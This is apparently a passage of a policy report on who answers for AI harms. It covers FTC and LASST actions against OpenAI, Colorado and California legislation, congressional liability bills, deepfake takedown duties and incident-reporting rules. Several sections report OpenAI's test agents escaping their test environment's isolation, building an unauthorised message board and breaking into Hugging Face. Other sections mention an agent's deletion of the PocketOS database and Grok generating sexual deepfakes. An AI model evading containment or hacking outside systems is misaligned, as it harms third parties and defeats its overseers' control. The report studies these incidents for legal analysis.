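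These remarks are consistent with his position on Rytr, where customers used the tool to write fake reviews. In the OpenAI case, the developer was using the tool itself. His principle is therefore strict towards a company that runs its own agents but lenient towards one that sells agents to others, and most businesses buy their agents. It would not settle a case like the PocketOS deletion, where four companies each had some control over the tool.

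The hammer comparison also fits the Hugging Face attack poorly, because a hammer does not pick its own target. OpenAI told its agents to break into software, but no one has shown that it told them to break into that company. Ferguson does not need to prove that it did to bring a case. The FTC Act prohibits unfair practices that cause consumers substantial injury they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. The agency has used this rule against companies with weak data security without claiming that they wanted hackers to get in. Proving substantial injury to consumers would be harder, since OpenAI reports that the agents obtained only limited private data from Hugging Face.

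Zweifel-Keegan notes that the FTC could also enforce the safety commitments that leading developers made at the White House in late September. This might be a simpler route in future because, like the states' deception claims, such a case would not depend on what caused an incident.

### *LASST v. OpenAI*

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public-interest law group, sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 September under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs challenge unlawful or unfair business practices. Lotz reports that LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer-access and fraud statutes, partly by disabling safeguards and giving agents tasks they could not solve as intended. LASST wants an injunction that would stop OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation,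 and from knowingly using unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public. It is not asking for compensation.

LASST was not the target of the attack, so it first has to show that it has a right to sue. It says the incident diverted its work and resources. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this is less of an obstacle than in many other states.

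Proving what OpenAI knew will be harder. AB 316 prevents OpenAI from arguing that its agents acted autonomously, but LASST must still meet the requirements of the laws it relies on. It alleges that employees or officers caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness." Courts usually find wilful blindness when someone strongly suspected a fact and deliberately avoided confirming it. The June advice to let the test continue supports the allegation, since staff already knew that agents were misusing an internal service. The July repairs weaken it, because a company that wants to stay ignorant does not normally take the service offline and fix it. On the public evidence, carelessness is easier to prove than wilful blindness. LASST's claim that the practices were unfair may therefore be stronger than its hacking claim, because it depends less on what OpenAI knew about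 Hugging Face.

The injunction's wording raises the same problem. If agents broke into another company and OpenAI again failed to notice, OpenAI could argue that it had not "knowingly" done anything the order prohibited. An order that required monitoring during tests, or a person's approval before a restart, would be easier to enforce.

### Speed and targets

The table measures each main response from OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July.

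| Response | Date (2026) | Days after disclosure | What it is aimed at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter from 15 attorneys general | 3 August | 13 | OpenAI's control of its tests |
| Senate subcommittee investigation | 9 September | 50 | The decision to keep testing, and AI's existential risks |
| Florida's injunction motion | 28 September | 69 | Further development of OpenAI's technology |
| *LASST v. OpenAI* | 29 September | 70 | Practices that let agents enter other companies' computers |
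| Reports of the FTC investigation | 30 September | 71 | Controls on agents at several organisations |

The dispute over whether the model or its managers were to blame does not seem to have slowed the authorities. The attorneys general wrote more than three weeks before OpenAI and METR published their reports, when nobody outside the company knew much about the cause. OpenAI's admission that the agents were its own mattered far more. Before that, Hugging Face knew it had been broken into but not by whom. If OpenAI had not traced the attack to its own agents, investigators would have had to start by identifying the attacker.

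No authority appears to have imposed a penalty or won a court order over the incident by early December. Four and a half months is too short to blame this on ambiguous blame alone or at all, since FTC investigations often take more than a year. Access to evidence is a more likely cause of delay, because OpenAI holds the logs that Casar asked for and the full record of who approved what. The law is another likely cause, since Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that gaps in liability remain, particularly for model developers.

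The dispute has had more influence on what the authorities are trying to change. The August letter and the LASST suit concern how OpenAI runs its tests, which is where Nguyen and colleagues want the attention. Florida's motion targets the technology, and Hawley's investigation covers both. None of the five targets the supplier whose software Casar criticised. The wider aims could be justified if agents at other companies behave in the same way, and the FTC seems to consider this possible, since it included Anthropic. But a broad inquiry into dangerous AI could end without establishing why OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, which its own managers could explain.

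## Legislative disputes over whether developers or deployers should answer

The authorities investigating OpenAI were using existing powers against a company that had admitted the agents were its own. A legislature writing a new law has no particular defendant and must decide in advance which kind of company will have a duty.

### How blame becomes a political issue

The political scientist Deborah Stone argued in Political Science Quarterly (1989) that people put up with a bad situation as long as they regard it as fate, and that it becomes a matter for government once someone persuades them that human action caused it and could prevent it. Stone calls such explanations causal stories. Politicians, companies and campaigners compete over them because each story puts the cost of a remedy on a different party.

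She sorts the stories by whether the action was deliberate and whether anyone intended the consequences. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter, gives floods as an example of an accidental story and cigarette makers as an example of an intentional one. The table applies her four types to an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers.

| Causal story | Action | Consequences | How someone might tell it |
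|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Deliberate | Intended | The company told the agent to attack this target |
| Inadvertent | Deliberate | Unintended | The company ran a dangerous test carelessly |
| Mechanical | Unguided | Intended | The agent carried out what its makers had trained it to do |
| Accidental | Unguided | Unintended | Nobody could have foreseen it |

Describing agents as "breaking loose" makes an incident sound like an accident, while critics of the word "rogue" are trying to present it as carelessness again. Stone also argued that explanations with many interacting causes are of little use in politics, because they leave nobody to take responsibility and no obvious place to intervene. Her argument is the best theoretical reason to expect legislatures to respond more weakly when an incident has many causes. In her account, though, the story only has to be simple, and nobody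 needs to have identified the culprit. The Westfield deepfake case, for example, was easy to describe as deliberate abuse even without knowing who did it.

*The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986) argues that politicians care more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. To avoid blame, politicians can keep a difficult issue off the agenda, pass the decision to someone else, find a scapegoat or join the popular side. A liability rule creates losers who know what they stand to lose, and unclear fault gives legislators a respectable reason to leave the matter to the courts. The theory is hard to test on a single law, because it can explain a delay as agenda control and a burst of legislation as joining the popular side.

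### How the public divides blame

In Weaver's account, politicians respond to voters, who may not divide blame as a court would. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports three experiments, with 1,153 participants, on how people blame AI systems, their developers and their users for harmful decisions. Explaining the system's decision did not change how much blame anyone received. When participants thought a decision was more harmful, they blamed the developer and the user more, but their view of the machine hardly changed. Whether they blamed the machine depended mostly on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine at all. The third experiment failed to change participants' beliefs about how autonomous the system was, so the results do not show whether calling an agent autonomous shifts blame away from the companies behind it.

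In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues published experiments on fatal crashes in cars that a person and a machine controlled together. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. The researchers expected the public to under-react to faulty software in such cars, and suggested that federal rules might work better than leaving the standard to juries. The *Benavides* verdict fits this pattern because the jury put most of the fault on the driver, although it also awarded punitive damages against Tesla.

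These studies measured blame but not what participants wanted governments to do about it. No experiment appears to have tested whether shifting blame from a user to a developer changes support for regulation, so the link between unclear blame and weak laws remains a guess.

### Colorado's AI Act

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI. It covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care, and required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Governor Jared Polis, who had signed it with reservations, put it on the agenda of a special session he called in August 2025, mainly to close a budget gap.

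Senator Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the 2024 law, proposed replacing it with simpler disclosure rules. Governing reports that a new clause in his bill would have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable if a system discriminated while the deployer was using it as designed. According to Simon, in *Colorado's AI Act*, the clause at first came with safe harbours that protected companies in some circumstances, but Rodriguez removed them during the Senate debate.

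Negotiators seemed to have a deal on Sunday 24 August, but by Monday morning it was falling apart, mainly over how liable developers and deployers should be, The Colorado Sun (2025) reported. Rodriguez told the Senate that business, consumer, labour and education groups had come together, but "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability." The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said in a statement carried by the Alamosa Citizen that the proposed deal "fell short". Simon, who favours the 2024 law, cites a count of about 150 lobbyists working on the bill for more than 100 companies and organisations. Rodriguez withdrew the liability clause too late to save the deal, then cut his bill down to a new start date of 30 June 2026. The House approved the five-month delay by 48 votes to 14, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five-Month Delay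 for Colorado’s AI Act* (2025).

By the following spring, the Trump administration was trying to limit state regulation of AI, and on 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the 2024 law (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Rodriguez and his colleagues introduced a replacement on 1 May. The Senate passed it by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Polis signed it on 14 May, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could still delay it.

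The privacy group EPIC lists the duty of care, risk management programmes and impact assessments among the requirements the legislature gave up. Under the new law, deployers mainly have to tell people when a system influences a decision about them, explain a bad outcome within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider it.

The replacement also addresses the question that caused the 2025 talks to fail. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), people who allege discrimination under existing state law can hold a developer liable as well as a deployer. Workday has been contesting the issue of developer liability in federal court. The judge or jury divides responsibility between the two under comparative fault. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured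 or contracted for. A vendor that advertises a tool for ranking applicants therefore probably cannot avoid liability by telling customers in the manual not to use the tool for hiring.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reads the law as ruling out joint and several liability, but the text creates no such liability while leaving in place whatever existing law allows. Suppose a rejected applicant wins $100,000, the court puts 60% of the fault on the vendor, and the vendor is bankrupt. Under the failed clause, she could have collected the full amount from the employer. Under the new law, she would get $40,000, unless some other rule made the employer cover the vendor's share.

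The law generally voids contract clauses that make a developer or deployer pay for the other's own discrimination. This does not protect a deployer that used the system in an unintended way, provided the developer had made the required disclosures. Elsewhere, contracts can override how a statute assigns liability. The campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) asserts, in a model bill for state legislatures, that leading developers routinely pass liability to customers who have little ability to test the models. The group's companion proposal would void such contracts and treat the developer as the model's manufacturer, unless someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably.

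The dispute in Colorado was mostly about who pays. Developers have a fair objection to joint liability, since a vendor cannot see how an employer uses its tool, just as the employer cannot examine the vendor's training data. But that was as true in May 2026 as in August 2025, and no new finding about who causes discriminatory decisions seems to have led to the compromise. By then, the cost to companies had changed, the court had issued its order, and the start date was approaching. The compromise also leaves out many of the companies that train AI models. A company whose component ends up in such a tool without its actual knowledge is not a "developer" under the law, so the fight was largely between integrators and deployers.

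### The EU's AI Liability Directive

Colorado's negotiators argued over how to divide a loss after someone had proved discrimination. The European Commission had tried to help claimants with proof through the AI Liability Directive, which it proposed on 28 September 2022 as a companion to the new Product Liability Directive. The proposal covered fault-based claims under each member state's law.

Its main tool was a rebuttable presumption. A claimant had to prove that the defendant had breached a duty of care meant to prevent that kind of harm, and that the AI system's output had caused the damage. If the breach had probably influenced the output, the court would presume that it had unless the defendant proved otherwise. Courts could also order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a pharmacy ignored an instruction to have a pharmacist check its AI assistant's replies,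 an injured patient would not have had to explain how that lapse led to the wrong dose.

The presumption could apply to a developer or a deployer, each for breaching its own duties, so the directive did not require legislators to choose between them. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, still objected that consumers would have to prove fault, and wanted the burden of proof reversed. The Future of Life Institute asked for strict liability for general-purpose AI. Technology industry associations argued that the AI Act and the revised product rules already dealt with the issue and that another law would add costs. Several governments doubted that the directive was necessary, and the member states never agreed a common position in the Council.

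The Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its February 2025 work programme, citing "no foreseeable agreement". It was promising to simplify regulation at the time, and that same week the US vice president, JD Vance, warned in a Paris speech that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The Commission denied giving in to American pressure. Axel Voss, the German conservative leading the Parliament's work on the proposal, said the withdrawal would leave businesses with legal uncertainty and benefit big technology companies. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal that October.

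The directive was proposed because the causes of AI failures are uncertain, and its opponents did not claim that those failures were easy to trace. The dispute was over who should bear the loss when the cause cannot be proven. Without the directive's presumption of causation, a claimant who proves a breach but cannot connect it to the AI's output loses the case, so withdrawing the directive left the loss with victims. Some opponents also objected to overlap with other laws, a legitimate concern that had little to do with fault.

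In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute describes renewed calls for liability rules from several members of the European Parliament, including Voss. They argue that people and businesses lack full protection when companies' experiments go wrong. The Commission is looking into reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents reached outside organisations during tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, maintains that the AI Act is enough. The Act can lead to fines for companies that break its rules, but it does not compensate victims.

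### California's SB 1047

In California, the dispute was over whether a law should regulate models at all. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, covered models that took more than $100 million and more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. They would also have needed a written safety plan, the ability to shut a model down and, from 2026, annual outside audits. The bill would have allowed the state attorney general to sue.

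Under SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, the original developer would have kept responsibility for many altered versions of its model. Another company would have taken over as developer if it spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The rule would have settled a question that might otherwise take years of litigation, but it relied on spending and computing, which are only rough guides to who caused a harm, since a cheap modification can remove a model's safeguards.

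Opponents wanted the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying models. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared a model to an electric motor, which can drive a blender or a guided bomb, and argued that it makes more sense to regulate the blender or the bomb than the motor. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected that a developer cannot predict everything that others will do with its model. Supporters, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, replied that only the developer can test a model before thousands of businesses build on it. The Institute for Law & AI argued in a commentary that the law should go further than a duty to have an adequate plan. If developers had to pay for catastrophes no matter what precautions they had taken, it argued, they would ask what makes a system safe instead of how to meet formal requirements.

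OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. Anthropic concluded, after amendments, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message he argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, and that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. Over the previous month he had signed 17 other bills on generative AI, several of them about deepfakes, where the wrongdoer is usually whoever made or spread the image. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which imposes narrower duties.

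Real uncertainty played a larger part here than in Colorado. No AI system had caused a critical harm, so nobody could check whether developers or deployers would have been better placed to prevent one. But uncertainty doesn't explain why the largest developers wanted the law to regulate uses of AI, which would have cost them less. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is evidence against relying on such rules alone. OpenAI's agents did the damage during an internal test, before there was any customer use for a regulator to examine.

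The Colorado and California bills drew opposite objections. California's SB 1047 put the duty on developers, and its critics wanted to regulate uses instead. Colorado regulated uses, and technology companies objected when legislators tried to make developers share the liability. Because the industry includes several kinds of company, it can make each argument in turn without any company being insincere.

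### Bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed very different ways to divide responsibility between developers and deployers. The table lists five proposals with rules on liability. None had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Sponsor and stage | Who would answer |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Senator Cynthia Lummis, introduced June 2025 | Professionals who use AI. Developers that disclose enough get a safe harbour |
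| AI LEAD Act | Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, introduced September 2025 | Developers under product liability, and deployers in some cases |
| Trump America AI Act | Senator Marsha Blackburn, discussion draft of March 2026 | Developers and deployers, each with a duty of care |
| CLAIM Act | Representative Lori Trahan, draft of October 2026 | Developers, whom third parties could sue more easily |
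| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, discussion draft of December 2026 | Developers, for unintended actions by their models against third parties |

Lummis's approach is the most favourable to developers. According to VentureBeat, developers gain protection from lawsuits in return for publishing information about their models, while doctors, lawyers and engineers remain subject to ordinary malpractice rules. This suits professionals who can recognise a bad answer, but it would do little for Moffatt, the Air Canada customer, who had no professional to check what the chatbot told him.

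Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer could be liable for a defective design, a failure to warn or a broken express promise, and strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous product. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the only exception to strict liability would be harm caused by a substantial modification of the system. A section-by-section summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates the product, which can include its developer, and counts anyone who substantially modifies the product as a developer. A company that fine-tunes a purchased model could therefore become a developer, and the laboratory that sold it could argue that the changes caused the harm. Rewording the bill would not settle who was at fault, because someone would still have to find out what the modification did.

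Blackburn's draft puts a duty of care on both developers and deployers, according to a summary on Mondaq. This avoids choosing between them but leaves courts to divide the responsibility, much as Colorado's new law does.

The later drafts concentrate on developers. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Trahan wants to clarify what developers owe when their agents cause harm. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the liability rules in the SAFE AI Act draft as ambitious. Much will depend on how the final text defines "unintended" and "third parties". A customer who orders an agent to commit fraud would presumably still be liable, since the agent did what the customer intended. The customer who chose the agent may not count as a third party, so after the PocketOS deletion, the car rental firms that relied on the database might have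 had a claim against Anthropic that PocketOS itself did not. Both definitions would be fairly easy to apply to the Hugging Face attack, because the developer ran the agents and the victim was a stranger.

Stone's theory fits the SAFE AI Act fairly well. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their "models break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems." The July attack made it possible to tell this simple story about an identifiable party. But legislators have not all drawn the same lesson. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators of both parties are pushing for civil and criminal liability for the users of advanced models as well as their makers.

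These proposals disagree much more about who should pay than about how AI failures happen. That disagreement is probably not the main reason Congress has passed none of them. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. One of them would have required transparency, incident reports and outside audits, none of which depends on deciding who compensates a victim. Congress has also fought for more than a year over whether federal law should override state AI laws. Hashim and colleagues regard it as a remarkable shift that none of the three main bills on advanced AI (the SAFE AI Act, Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act) would override stronger state laws.

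The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any of these proposals that have not passed by then. Under the SAFE AI Act draft, most measures would take another 18 months to come into effect.

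## Rules that assign duties before blame is settled

The liability bills before Congress mostly deal with who pays after an AI system has done harm, so their sponsors have to agree on who should answer for it. Legislators can avoid much of that argument by assigning duties based on a company's role, such as running the platform, holding the licence or selling the system. American employers, for example, must already report a worker's death on the job to the safety regulator within eight hours, whether or not they did anything wrong.

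A company breaks a rule like this by failing to do something specific, such as removing an image or reporting a crash. The regulator has to prove that failure, but it does not first have to work out who caused the harm. Even strict liability requires a link between the injury and one company's product.

### Deepfakes and the duty to remove them

Sexual deepfakes suit this approach because their makers are often anonymous. Richards and colleagues found that incidents with no known developer or deployer, most of them deepfakes, drew the strongest demands for legislation. In April 2025, after the Westfield school case of October 2023, New Jersey made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to produce or share deceptive AI-generated media for an unlawful purpose.

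A case in Aledo, Texas, in the same month as the one in Westfield, had more influence on the federal law. A classmate had made fake nude pictures of several girls. People there knew who he was, but copies stayed on Snapchat for about nine months, until the office of Senator Ted Cruz contacted the company. Knowing who made the pictures did not help the girls, because they had no legal way to make a platform take the images down.

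Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. One part makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones, so prosecutors have to identify who published them. The other part has, since 19 May 2026, required platforms that host users' content to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The victim has to identify the image and state in good faith that it was published without consent. The platform does not have to find out who made it, and nobody has to show that the platform did anything wrong before the request arrived. The FTC can treat a failure to comply as an unfair or deceptive practice.

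The duty begins only after a victim has found the image and complained, by which time many people may have seen it. It also does not address the software that made the image, which may belong to a company that hosts no users' content.

### Grok's images on X

In the Grok case, the platform also supplied the software. In late December 2025, users of the social network X found that Grok would undress people in photographs on request, and Grok's account posted the results publicly. Elon Musk controls both xAI, which trained the model, and X, which built it into its site.

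According to Computer Weekly, the research group AI Forensics examined posts mentioning Grok from the last week of December and found that 53% contained people in "minimal attire", 81% of whom presented as women. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The Center extrapolated that figure from a sample and counted images that appeared to show children.

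X held its users responsible, saying that anyone "using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). This was partly fair, since users had typed the requests, and from 6 February creating or requesting such an image was also a crime in Britain. But X could control what Grok would do. Politis' *'X' Rated* reports that X eventually stopped Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing for any user, and banned users who had made sexualised images of children.

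Regulators acted before deciding whether the users or the company were to blame. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within days of the first reports and lifted the blocks after X promised safeguards. In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Under the Online Safety Act, a platform must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it, and remove it quickly. These duties concern what the platform did, so X cannot defend itself simply by showing that a user wrote the prompt, though it can still argue that its precautions were proportionate. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) gives the maximum fine as £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

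The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) cites Articles 34 and 35, which oblige X to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its services. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published mentioned Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. X may argue that Grok is a separate service, but Vergnolle concludes from the legal and technical links between the two that Grok is either part of X or a related system that X had to assess. The Commission can decide this largely from X's own documents, without tracing any image to its maker.

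Neither regulator had reached a decision by early December 2026. Ofcom ran tests with its own accounts in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert. In October, after X had fixed gaps in its age checks, Ofcom dropped the child-protection part of the case to concentrate on illegal content. Before it can fine X, it must issue a provisional finding that X broke the law and let X reply. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Grok was still producing sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented.

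The duties therefore helped regulators open cases within weeks but have not yet led to a penalty over Grok. The EU fined X €120 million in late 2025, but that fine was for the site's blue checkmarks (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). In September the US Justice Department asked to support X's court challenge to the fine. Vergnolle describes intense American pressure on the EU to enforce the law less, which could slow the Grok case no matter how clear X's duties are.

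Duties of this kind also do not apply to companies outside the category that the legislature chose. The Online Safety Act covers services on which users share content with each other, search services and pornography sites. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it could investigate Grok's images on X but not the creation of illegal images in xAI's standalone Grok service, where a user talks only to the chatbot, even though the same model could produce the same picture in both. Britain's data protection regulator could investigate both companies because its law applies to whoever processes personal data. Its inquiry covers how xAI developed Grok as well as how X used it.

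### The EU's ban on nudification tools

The EU then changed its law to ban AI nudification tools. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act did not include the ban. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the member states added it to their negotiating position in March 2026, about two months after the Grok scandal. The ban, which The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) calls the "Grok amendment", took effect on 2 December.

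The ban covers AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks it if the system is meant to make such material, or if the system's design makes such material foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. A deployer breaks it only by using the system specifically to make such material. xAI could not defend itself under this rule by blaming users, because foreseeable misuse counts. Fault still matters in judging whether the safeguards were reasonable, but regulators can test that by trying the product.

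A clear duty is of little use unless somebody enforces it. A day after the ban began, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification websites. The Brussels Times adds that 81 members of the European Parliament had complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing it. Apple, Google and Meta are easier to find than an anonymous website, and Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026) reports that the Commission is also asking them how they keep such apps from spreading.

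### When a company has to report

Reporting rules give regulators information before anyone has settled the cause of an incident, but they differ in how closely the system must be linked to the harm.

NHTSA's reporting duty is the easiest to trigger. Its June 2021 order requires companies that make or operate vehicles with driver assistance or automated driving to report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. For driver assistance, the crash must also be serious, for example because someone died or an airbag inflated. The 30 seconds matter because a system can switch itself off just before impact. In 16 Autopilot crashes that NHTSA analysed in 2022, the system gave up control less than one second before impact on average. Without the 30-second window, Tesla could have argued that the driver was in control when each car crashed.

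Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report any "serious incident", which the Act defines as one in which a system "directly or indirectly" leads to death or another listed harm. The definition requires a causal link but allows for a long chain of causes. A provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The provider therefore makes the first assessment of causation, although it has the most to lose from a finding that its system caused the harm.

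California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers of the most powerful models must report. Three require actual harm: death or injury caused by tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), death or injury caused by losing control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth, which requires no harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the developer was running a test designed to provoke such deception. Sidhu and colleagues report that New York has adopted the same definition.

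| Rule | Who reports | Link between system and harm | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA order | Maker or operator of the vehicle | System on within 30 seconds of the crash | Five days for serious crashes, since a 2025 amendment |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 |
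| SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | Harm must result from a listed failure, except for deception | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life |

Article 73's reporting duty is probably in force with almost nobody yet required to follow it. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* lists 2 August 2026 as the date when the Act's remaining provisions began to apply, and the EU did not postpone Article 73. But the article binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the section that classifies systems as high-risk will not apply until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

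### Testing the definitions on the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI admitted that its own agents attacked Hugging Face, which makes the attack a useful test of these definitions. NHTSA's order covers only vehicles. If a similar order for AI agents had required a report whenever an agent was running within 30 seconds of an unauthorised entry into another company's computers, OpenAI would have had to report the attack whether the model or the managers were to blame. It could not have done so, however, until it connected its agents with the break-in. The order would also not have covered the message board that staff found in June, because the agents had built it inside OpenAI's own systems.

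Article 73 would probably not have covered the attack either, because the Act generally exempts testing before a product goes on the market, and OpenAI was testing its models for itself. Otherwise, causation would have been easy to show, and access to private data might count as a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. Article 55 comes closer, since it separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but OpenAI could still dispute whether that duty covers an internal test.

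SB 53's loss-of-control clause does not apply because nobody was hurt, although the agents were arguably out of OpenAI's control. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and the attack caused nothing on that scale. To argue that the deception clause applies, California could point to the agents' unauthorised message board and to how they got round the test environment's isolation. OpenAI could reply that the agents were not trying to hide from its staff. Its strongest argument might be the clause's exception for tests, since this test was meant to provoke hacking, but the exception fits poorly because hacking a target is not the same as deceiving the developer. Reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public-records law, so outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI filed one.

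None of these difficulties comes from unclear blame. The attack falls outside Article 73 because of the kind of system and the stage of development, and may fall outside SB 53 because nobody was injured. Legislators could cover attacks like this by adding unauthorised access to other companies' computers to the list, without changing the law's causation requirements.

### Naming the responsible company in advance

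Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system normally has the heaviest duties, such as risk management, technical documentation and an assessment before sale. Under Article 25, another company takes over these duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

Suppose an employer buys access to a general-purpose chatbot and sets it up to rank job applicants. Recruitment is on the Act's high-risk list, so the employer becomes the provider of the new system, even if the chatbot's bias came entirely from its original training. The original provider must normally supply information and technical access, unless it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The EU postponed these provisions, so for recruitment they start on 2 December 2027.

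The advantage is that a regulator investigating biased rankings would know on the first day whom to approach. But somebody still has to decide whether a modification was substantial, which can be as technical a question as the one the rule replaced. The bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 tried to avoid that problem with a spending and computing threshold.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", to take responsibility for how a car drives before the government can authorise the car as self-driving. The company must be of good repute and able to meet its obligations. When the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving. They must take over when the car properly signals them to, and they remain responsible for matters such as insurance. If the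 car breaks traffic rules, the government can fine the company or suspend its authorisation. Companies that run cars with nobody in charge need a separate licence.

Under these rules, a prosecutor would not have to choose between a driver and the software as Arizona's did after the Tempe crash. But the Act moves responsibility only for cars that pass its self-driving test. A driver using a system that needs constant supervision, like Autopilot, would stay legally responsible for the driving. A dispute like the one in *Benavides*, over a distracted driver and a permissive design, could therefore happen in Britain too. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so it has not yet been applied to a serious crash.

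### Investigation without blame

Aviation separates finding the cause of an accident from deciding who pays for it. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, an accident investigation is meant only to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board lets manufacturers and airlines contribute technical staff, but not lawyers or insurers, to its investigations. Federal law bars anyone from using the board's reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but lawyers can still use much of the factual material its investigators collect.

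The United States also offers leniency in return for reports of aviation near misses. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports of their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes the names. The system works partly because NASA cannot punish anyone. If someone files within ten days, the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation, though the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

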